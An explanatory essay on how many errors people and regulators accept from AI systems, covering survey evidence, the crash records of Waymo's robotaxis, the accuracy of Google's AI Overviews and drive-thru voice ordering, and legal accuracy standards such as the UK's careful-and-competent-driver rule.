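Survey questions that ask people for a limit on errors leave out what they would get in return for accepting more. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch had 3,971 Americans on a paid online platform choose between a human and an algorithm for one of four decisions: a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a disputed traffic fine. Each person started with a randomly assigned decision-maker, read descriptions of both, and could then switch. The descriptions gave each decision-maker's error rate as high, low or unknown.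 The algorithm could also be faster or offer a better deal, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300.

| | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Same price and speed | 38% |
| Algorithm faster | 47% |
| Algorithm offers a better price | 57% |
| Algorithm often wrong, human's error rate unknown, same price | 26% |
| Algorithm often wrong, human's error rate unknown, algorithm offers a better price | 42% |

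In Bambauer and Risch's survey, 52.2 percent of respondents chose an algorithm over a human. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, they cite this as evidence against the idea that people reject algorithms. But the algorithm in the survey was never slower or more expensive than the human, which raised the total. When the two were otherwise equal and neither error rate was known, 65 percent chose the human. That share was 60 percent when both error rates were low and 64 percent when both were high.

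They also conclude that price mattered more than accuracy, which their percentages only partly support. A better price raised the algorithm's share by 18 points, from 43 to 61 percent. When one judge had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 percent chose the more accurate, 24 points more than an even split. The survey does show that many people will trade accuracy for money, though even then most refused an algorithm that was often wrong.

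Higher stakes made people somewhat more likely to want a human. 56 percent chose a person for the traffic fine, while 56.4 percent chose the algorithm for the gift card. People were also more likely to choose the algorithm if they had started with it, as 62 percent of that group kept it, while 42 percent of those who started with a human switched to it. This fits the experiments in which people judged an algorithm's mistakes less harshly, relative to a person's, when the algorithm was the established choice.

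### What patients with eye disease ranked first

Macular disease damages central vision, and some patients need regular scans to show whether they need more injections. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked readers of a patient charity's newsletter to rank 13 versions of a scan-reading service from best to worst. The versions differed in who read the scan first, how often the result was wrong, how long it took and whether anyone checked it. From 181 complete rankings, the researchers calculated how much each feature added to or subtracted from a version's appeal.

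| Feature | Option | Effect on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Human | +0.012 |
| | AI | −0.012 |
| Error rate | 5% | +0.860 |
| | 10% | +0.069 |
| | 20% | −0.930 |
| Result within | One day | +0.197 |
| | Two days | +0.099 |
| | Four days | −0.296 |
| Second reader | Human | +0.901 |
| | AI | +0.744 |
| | None | −1.650 |

On average, patients barely cared whether a human or an AI read the scan first. Switching the first reader from AI to a human added 0.024 to a version's appeal, while cutting the error rate from 10 to 5 percent added 0.791. At that rate, a human first reader added as much appeal as about 0.15 percentage points of accuracy, far less than the 4.5 points by which the Copenhagen staff favored their colleagues.

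Having a second reader mattered about as much to patients as the error rate. Judging by these scores, patients preferred a service with a 20 percent error rate and an AI checker to one with a 5 percent error rate and no checker. This is a poor choice if the error rates describe the finished result, but patients may have assumed that the checker would catch most of the mistakes.

The average may also hide disagreement, because some patients probably ranked human readers higher and others ranked AI higher, so their preferences cancelled out. A consistent minority wrote that humans should make decisions about humans, and the most frequent comment was that AI should assist while a person makes the final decision. The participants were volunteers, and 193 of the 374 who started didn't finish, some probably because the ranking task was hard for people with poor sight. People who said they knew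 most about AI were the least keen on it as a checker.

### At work, at home and in surgery

For *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) surveyed 300 English-speaking adults in September 2024 about how important it was that the AI tools they used were accurate. Of the 170 who answered for both work and personal life, 24.1 percent said accuracy was extremely important at work, compared with 8.8 percent in their personal lives. Including those who answered "very important", the figures were 67.0 and 32.9 percent.

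The break-even formula implies a difference like this if mistakes at work have worse consequences. But the survey measured how important accuracy was to people, not how many errors they would accept. It also let people decide for themselves what "accurate" meant, so someone who answered "extremely important" might still accept one error in ten.

In 2021, before chatbots had made AI familiar to most doctors, Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues asked 161 German surgeons how good an AI system would have to be compared with specialists of varying experience. They published the results in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). For screening, such as finding fractures, 41 percent wanted AI to match or beat a specialist with more than 15 years' experience. For treatment decisions, such as whether to operate, 59 percent wanted this.

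The surgeons were also warier of AI in treatment decisions than in diagnosis when a senior specialist had the last word. Eighty-five percent would consider having the specialist make a diagnosis after reviewing an AI's reading of images, but only 70 percent would consider having the specialist choose a treatment based on the AI's analysis. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, but a limit set by comparison with senior specialists still has an advantage over a fixed percentage, because it allows for how hard the task is. A hospital could test it by giving the same cases to the software and to its senior specialists.

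### How safe a self-driving car must be

Researchers have asked about self-driving cars more often than about any other use of AI. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China, asking some about human-driven traffic and the others about self-driving traffic. Participants rated the acceptability of a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers worked out how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as deaths became more frequent, then compared the death rates that the same share would accept from each kind of traffic. The accepted rate for self-driving cars was four to five times lower.

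The researchers calculated the figure "four to five times as safe" by comparing the answers of two separate groups. This is a strength of the survey, since participants could not deliberately set a stricter limit for the self-driving car. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5 compared with 4.7 in China. For injuries the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

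They then tested the result directly by describing a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. On a 10-point scale, 120 young Koreans rated their willingness to ride in it at 5.6, against 6.0 for a taxi with an average human driver, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier group had rated a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver at 4.6. The researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so a smaller advantage might also have been enough. People were still more afraid of the safer self-driving taxi than of the human driver.

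### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested another explanation for these demands. Most people think they drive better than average, a bias called the better-than-average effect. Someone who believes they are far safer than average would see a car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver as less safe than their own driving.

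In their first study, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do. The median answer was 66 percent. They also said how much safer than the average human driver either a self-driving car or a ride-hailing driver would have to be before they would ride. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The safer people thought their own driving was, the more safety they demanded.

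Those answers don't quite prove that people overestimated themselves. If one driver in ten has ten crashes and the other nine have none, the average is one crash, and nine drivers in ten are safer than average. The researchers' second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. If all drivers answered accurately, the median would be at most 50 percent, however crashes are distributed, but the median answer was 76 percent.

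A third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether correcting this belief would lower the demand. The researchers told half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as an example. These people put themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for those who weren't told. They also set a lower standard for a human driver, but not reliably for a self-driving car. Overall, people wanted the car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and the human to be safer than 68 percent.

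The better-than-average effect therefore helps explain why people want a very safe driver of either kind, but not why they want more from the machine. The 11-point gap between the two is a real double standard, though a much smaller one than a reader might infer from the 79 percent figure alone. The link between how people rate their own driving and how much safety they demand may also be partly an artifact, because they answered both questions on similar sliders, and someone who pushes one slider far to the right may do the same with the other.

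Newer British surveys suggest that people are less demanding when the question is simpler. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the research firm DG Cities. The survey compared self-driving cars with a competent and careful human driver, the standard British law had recently adopted.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use the car |
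|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half of these people would use a car that was slightly safer than a careful driver, while only 11 percent of the Americans would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than an average driver. A careful driver is a higher standard, which explains some of the difference. The word "slightly" may also sound better than "10 percent", and the Americans had to choose their own minimum on a scale that ran up to a car with no accidents.

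People are also readier to allow self-driving cars than to ride in them. According to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, DG Cities found that support for their widespread use rose from under half to nearly three quarters if the cars cut serious injuries and deaths by just 5 percent. Most people don't know how large that benefit would be. Respondents to the December 2024 survey guessed, on average, that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, but the official figure was 29,711.

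DG Cities also helped to run six workshops with 84 people for Britain's Department for Transport, which published the results in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Most participants thought the average driver was too low a standard. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average. When they discussed particular accidents, they tended to assume that a careful driver would have avoided them, so a real crash could make a standard they had accepted seem too lenient. One non-driver argued for giving self-driving cars the same leniency as people, who don't all lose their licenses when one of them has an accident. The participants were not a representative sample, but unlike survey respondents they had hours to question experts before answering.

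### What people do despite their limits

People regularly live with risks that they say are unacceptable. In the South Korean survey, half of participants would accept at most about one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven traffic, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the limit was about 0.2 and the estimated rate was 18.8, roughly 90 times as high. If people acted on these limits, few would travel by road in either country. They travel because they need to get to work and the alternatives are worse.

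Some of the mismatch arises because tiny probabilities are hard to judge, but the German survey used simple counts out of 100 and shows a similar pattern. People who think that about 20 in 100 credit ratings are wrong, and would accept only about 5, still apply for loans because the lender chooses the scoring system. The limit they state is a better guide to what they would complain about, or want the government to forbid, than to what they would refuse to use.

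Experience may also change the answers. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Forty percent of those who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't. Riding may not have caused the whole difference, since enthusiasts are likely to try the cars first. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride could separate the effect of riding from earlier enthusiasm. The evidence for how safe the cars are is in their crash records, not in these answers.

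Surveys show what makes people more or less willing to accept errors more reliably than they show how many errors people would accept. They consistently find that people want fewer errors when more is at stake, and that a checker or a lower price makes a system more attractive. The acceptable number of errors changes with the comparison, the wording and whether people have to choose between real options. Anyone predicting whether staff or customers will use a system should therefore describe the alternatives in full, including the cost and the wait, and ask people to choose. The Copenhagen team wanted the knee software to free radiologists for more complicated scans, but their two questions didn't mention this, so the 6.8 percent limit can't show how many errors the staff would have accepted in exchange for that time.

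## Error records of systems in public use

A system that has run in public for years has a record of real errors, including ones in situations that no test designer would have thought of. Comparing its errors with human errors is hard because nobody arranges for people to handle the same cases under the same conditions. Researchers have to piece the comparison together from records kept for other purposes.

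### Which crashes count

Self-driving taxis have the most thoroughly studied record, most of it from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. US rules have required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. Until June 2025 the rules covered almost any physical contact, so scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and they leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Comparing raw totals would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

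Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to count both kinds of crash in the same way. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

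For each incident, three researchers read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two had to agree. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene usually didn't. The researchers answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Waymo accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of the 89 the car had no human driver. Only Waymo published its mileage, so it is the only company with a crash rate.

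Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which the driverless cars didn't yet use. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends on the researchers' judgment that the 308 other Waymo incidents were too minor to report to the police. The two rates would be equal if 139 of those incidents had been serious enough to report. The federal reports allow a rough check because they note whether the police became involved, which happened in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take these shares as a sign that they overcounted, but the third group is so large that the shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more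 than the 159 they counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes instead of 64. The rate would then be 1.66 per million miles, still 59 percent below the human one.

### Why the cities differ

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
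| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes. The 95 percent interval for Waymo's crash rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so its cars could have been much safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

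Waymo's rate hardly varied across the other three cities, and most of the spread comes from the human figures. The human rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed on the city's busier streets. Human drivers there probably crash more often than 2.40 times per million miles, so Waymo's lead in San Francisco is probably larger than 35 percent. In Phoenix the comparison probably overstates Waymo's lead, because Arizona's threshold for reporting a crash was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human total includes more minor crashes.

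### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own published comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. The company's percentages imply the following totals.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |

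Three serious crashes is a small count, but human drivers would be expected to have had 58. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, its true rate would still be at least 85 percent below the human one. The extra miles also make comparisons of rarer crashes more certain. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above the human one, but the interval ran from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's longer record has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where the company would expect 65 from human drivers.

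Waymo's choice of human baseline makes its lead over human drivers look bigger in some places. For San Francisco, it assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts the police figures for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from a further adjustment for the busy streets where its cars drive. That adjustment is reasonable in principle but large. Measured against 1.9, Waymo's cars in San Francisco would have 64 percent fewer injury crashes than people, rather than 90 percent fewer.

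Waymo's injury rate is also lower partly because its cars are sometimes empty when they crash. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. If those crashes had hurt people as often as the crashes with passengers did, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 40 percent higher, but still roughly three quarters below the human rate.

### What the critics say

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* objects that the researchers threw out most of the data and compared a handful of robotaxi crashes with millions of human ones. Both objections are weak. The researchers excluded scrapes because people don't report theirs, and the large human sample makes the comparison more precise. The small number of robotaxi crashes does limit precision, but the interval of 60 to 75 percent already reflects that. Jalopnik's objection about speed is stronger. Nearly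 half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage figures to adjust for this.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) collected the doubts of independent researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument responded in *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that the evidence already pointed to a very large safety advantage. The IIHS study, published six months after Zipper's article, provides much of the analysis Liu wanted, although its mileage data still come from Waymo.

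Deaths are harder to judge. Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, who notes that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over the 127 million miles they had then driven. That is one per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. But the Waymo figure includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, and Zipper notes that the cars weren't directly responsible for either. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Teoh and colleagues count every human driver involved in a fatal crash, which is how Waymo's cars were counted, and found 4,895 over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles.

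Two crashes against an expected 2.8 are too few to show who is safer. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, accepts that the company has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, put the mileage needed at about 2 billion in Zipper's article and at a billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

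Koopman and Liu also point out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about the current one. Koopman would restart the count after each major update. This would guard against a bad update, but a company that often improves its cars might never have enough miles to prove anything. The results so far have been fairly steady. Earlier studies put the crash rate of Waymo, or of the Google project it grew out of, at 64 and 55 percent below the human rate.

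Zipper also argues that cheap, pleasant robotaxis would make people travel more by car. If the cars are 20 percent safer and total driving grows by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent. The arithmetic is right (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), but this effect matters mainly if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If every car had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, driving would have to more than triple before total crashes rose.

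### The blackout and the freeway ban

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as programmed, and sometimes sent a request to remote staff before going ahead. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights on, sometimes several at one intersection, and human drivers honked and went around them. A city supervisor called for a hearing.

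Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people hold machines and human drivers to different standards. Slotkin points out that Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections in one night with no crashes or injuries. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and those deaths didn't make the news. Slotkin concludes that "being safe and feeling safe are not the same" and blames drivers' belief that they are better than average.

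The conclusion is sounder than the comparison used to support it. The 115 deaths come from driving across the whole country, while Waymo covers less than a million miles a day. At the national rate, human drivers covering that distance each day would typically go months without killing anyone, so a night without a death is expected from either. Waymo's record over 271 million miles is much stronger evidence. The better-than-average effect is also only part of the explanation for people's demands on self-driving cars, because Shariff and colleagues found that correcting it didn't reliably lower those demands.

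The blackout also showed that Waymo's cars could get stuck together because they shared one remote team, whereas human drivers mostly fail one at a time. A crash rate can't reveal this. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing this human "babysitting" by remote staff. The crash record includes the staff's help because it measures the cars as they actually run, but it shows how the cars do when the staff can keep up, which the staff couldn't do on December 20.

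Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but argues that collisions are too narrow a measure. Collision counts leave out robotaxis that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles, as well as the traffic that empty cars add. One report it cites found that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber's and Lyft's. These are real harms, and the break-even formula can include them, but they need a human comparison as much as crashes do. Human drivers also park in bike lanes and pass stopped school buses, and Streetsblog doesn't say how often they or robotaxis do so. It prefers public transport, whose passengers die at about a tenth of the rate that drivers do. A city that could move its passengers onto trains might reject robotaxis even if they were much safer than cars with drivers.

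The harshest official response came in November 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. Three had driven into a closed section of Route 101 the week before, and another seemed to try to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

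The ban is more reasonable than Waymo's excellent record might suggest. Waymo's published comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, and the IIHS study left freeways out, so neither measures how the cars do on freeways. The state had also restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the cars kept entering construction zones after the company made its corrections. Because every car runs the same software, a regulator can expect the mistake to recur until someone fixes it, and should not wait for a road worker to die before acting. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

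Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people get into these cars expecting them to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. He also thinks the cars must become "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to spread. By Waymo's figures, its cars already have serious-injury crashes on city streets at about a twentieth of the human rate.

### Wrong answers per hour

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 test questions through Google in October 2025, when the overviews ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after a switch to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the overviews were right 85 percent of the time in the first test and 91 percent in the second, which at Google's scale still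 means millions of wrong answers every hour.

That claim depends on some assumptions. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9 percent of the overviews were wrong, there would be 51 million wrong answers an hour. But many searches show no overview, and ordinary questions may be easier than those in the test. The table gives the number of wrong answers an hour, in millions, under different assumptions.

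| Share of searches with an overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 12.8 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 25.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 |

The claim of "millions an hour" therefore holds under most of these assumptions, and fails only if overviews are both rare and much more accurate than the test suggests. But it is a poor guide to whether Google should show overviews. People would make the same searches without them, so the errors of whatever they used instead would be multiplied by the same volume. The volume also multiplies the right answers, which outnumber the wrong ones ten to one even on the hard test.

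Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". The test, SimpleQA, contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the test should overstate the error rate on simple factual searches. Oumi also used an AI model to mark the answers, which adds errors in both directions, and Google can give different answers to the same search seconds apart. Measuring the error rate on ordinary searches would require a random sample of real ones, which only Google has.

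### What the reader would have found instead

The Decoder points out that the study did not compare Google's answers with what users would have learned from ordinary search results. Three of the mistakes give some idea of how that comparison might have gone. Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. It also found the right tourism page for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. In both cases, a user who opened the page could have got the answer right. For the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, the overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted each other, and a person reading them could easily have picked the wrong year too.

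Three examples are too few to show how often each happens. A better test would randomly assign people to search with or without overviews, give them the same questions and a normal amount of time, and check whether what they believe at the end is correct. People without overviews would also make mistakes, and some would give up before finding an answer. An overview that is right 91 percent of the time could easily be more accurate than they are on average, while still misleading people on questions they could have answered correctly by clicking one link.

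Readers depend on the links to catch mistakes. The share of correct answers that their linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37 percent with Gemini 2 to 56 percent with Gemini 3. Given the accuracy figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 percent. The newer overviews were wrong less often but harder to check. That is an improvement for a question about a museum's opening date but may not be for one about the dose of a medicine. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, doesn't measure how often the overviews make harmful mistakes.

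### Ordering a burger

McDonald's tested software, developed by IBM from 2021, that took spoken orders at its drive-thrus. In June 2021 Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive of McDonald's, told investors that the software was about 85 percent accurate at ten Chicago restaurants and that employees had to step in on about a fifth of orders. If the 85 percent referred only to orders that the software finished alone, it got about 68 of every 100 orders right without help. A year later Peter Saleh, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG, said that its accuracy was in the low 80s and that McDonald's wanted 95 percent or more. The trial had spread to more than 100 restaurants by the time McDonald's ended it in July 2024. Customers had posted videos of the software adding bacon to ice cream and ringing up hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets.

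Mystery shoppers in those years found that about 85 percent of drive-thru orders were right when people took them, but that figure includes the kitchen's mistakes because the shoppers checked the food in the bag. If the order-taker and the kitchen each get 92 percent of orders right, together they get 0.92 × 0.92, or 85 percent, right. With the same kitchen, software that was 85 percent accurate would lower the combined figure to 78 percent, and software that was 95 percent accurate would raise it to 87 percent. On these assumptions, McDonald's demand for 95 percent accuracy held the software to a standard slightly above its staff's 92 percent.

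Mistakes in a burger order do little harm, and the customer can usually correct them on the spot, but the corrections take up the time the software is supposed to save. An employee who has to step in once every five orders must keep listening to the headset. The bank check reader of the 1990s also passed about a fifth of its work to people, but an operator could deal with the rejected checks later, in a batch, whereas a driver at the speaker needs help right away.

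Some vendors had off-site workers do part of the listening. Presto, which sold voice ordering to several American chains, disclosed in 2023 that such workers helped with more than 70 percent of orders. Other chains have kept using the software with staff as a backup. Wendy's planned to have it in at least 500 restaurants by the end of 2025, and McDonald's said when it dropped IBM's system that it still expected to use voice ordering in the future. Taco Bell had it at more than 500 drive-thrus by August 2025, when a video spread of a customer ordering 18,000 cups of water to reach a person. Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, said then that employees might do better at very busy restaurants with long lines. Using employees instead of the software at those restaurants would be abstention by location, which a chain can adopt without making the software more accurate.

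### What made a record good enough

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why the owner of the least harmful of these systems switched it off, while the system that can kill people now gives more than half a million rides a week.

| | Human comparison | Worst likely error | Size of the record | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on city streets | Measured by IIHS and by Waymo | Death | 271 million miles | Remote staff, if the car stops and asks |
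| Waymo on freeways | Neither study has one | Death of a road worker | Not in either comparison | Often nobody in time |
| AI Overviews | None | Unknown | 4,326 test questions, asked twice | The reader, if the links support the answer |
| Drive-thru ordering | Rough, and mixed with kitchen errors | Wrong food | A few published percentages | The customer and the staff, at once |

Comparing a system's error rate with people's matters most where nobody can catch its mistakes. A passenger in a Waymo can't correct its driving, so the case for the car depends on how its crash rate compares with that of human drivers. A restaurant using AI could do without a precise comparison, because its managers could see within a day whether the system had reduced the staff's work.

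The number of cases matters more as errors become rarer and more serious. A few thousand orders would be enough to tell whether drive-thru software is 85 or 95 percent accurate, but 271 million miles of driving are not enough to compare death rates.

Outsiders could not tell whether the driverless cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed more or less often than people, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed for the comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of its driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, two of them with serious injuries. Waymo's driverless cars had 64, also with two serious injuries. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car, and the car dragged her 20 feet to the curb. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the incident. General Motors closed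 the company in December 2024, though a good crash rate might not have saved it.

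## Accuracy standards in law and product approval

The IIHS researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because the cars had already covered 50 million miles. Regulators usually have to decide whether to allow a product before it has a record like that, and they have set their standards in four main ways.

| Type of standard | Example | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
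|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least the safety of careful and competent human drivers | Detailed principles still in draft |
| Fixed number | US authorization of IDx-DR, an eye-disease test | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity as trial goals | On the market since 2018 |
| Duty without a number | EU AI Act, Article 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the supplier must state | Applies from December 2027 |
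| Near perfection | US voting machine rules | At most one error in 500,000 ballot positions in testing | Federal law since 2002 |

### The careful and competent driver

The UK Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer with the cars than without them.

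The "careful and competent driver" standard comes from the law on human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls it the legal benchmark for assessing them, and a driver who falls below it can be charged with careless driving. A careful and competent driver is safer than an average one. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation paper on the principles, explains that the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless.

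Suppose such drivers cover 10 percent of all miles and crash six times as often per mile as careful ones. If careful drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average would have 1.35, which is 35 percent more than a careful driver. It would make the roads safer but fail the comparison with careful drivers. On these assumptions, Waymo's cars, with 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in general, would pass easily.

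The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, also considered requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents to their consultation disagreed about which to choose. The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2023) called the government's proposed standard of a competent and careful driver "too weak and too vague".

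The British government defends requiring self-driving cars to match a careful and competent human driver, which critics call too weak, on the grounds that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked people to describe a driver who was better than careful and competent, many listed behaviors that others had attributed to a careful and competent one. It also argues that a stricter British rule would delay self-driving cars and any reduction in deaths they bring.

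The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because the draft contains no crash rate. *Automated vehicles* explains that British trials are too small to test whether cars meet one, that human crash rates vary between types of road, and that some police forces' records are unreliable. The small size of the trials is a strong reason. If careful drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 3 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that they did no worse.

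The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe how the car should behave, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The first includes obeying temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks. Waymo's cars would have broken this principle by entering construction zones on California freeways, although this did not raise their crash rate. But a car could behave well in every test and still crash in a situation nobody thought to test. The Act therefore also requires the transport secretary to report every year on how safe the cars have been in use.

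If a company does compare its cars with human drivers, the draft says the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary crash statistics don't separate those drivers from the rest, so someone will have to estimate their crash rate. For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the human benchmark more concretely, as a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

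The government ran the consultation until September 2026 and plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Lightwood, the minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025) that the whole Act was on track to take effect in the second half of 2027.

Even a good standard at approval may not keep a car safe for its whole life, because a badly adjusted sensor could make it less safe than the one the regulator tested. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the motor trade's professional body objected to the draft safety rules because they set no requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the cars.

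### The UN's version

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved standards for automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must keep monitoring it after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft rules use a "safety case" instead of a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough.

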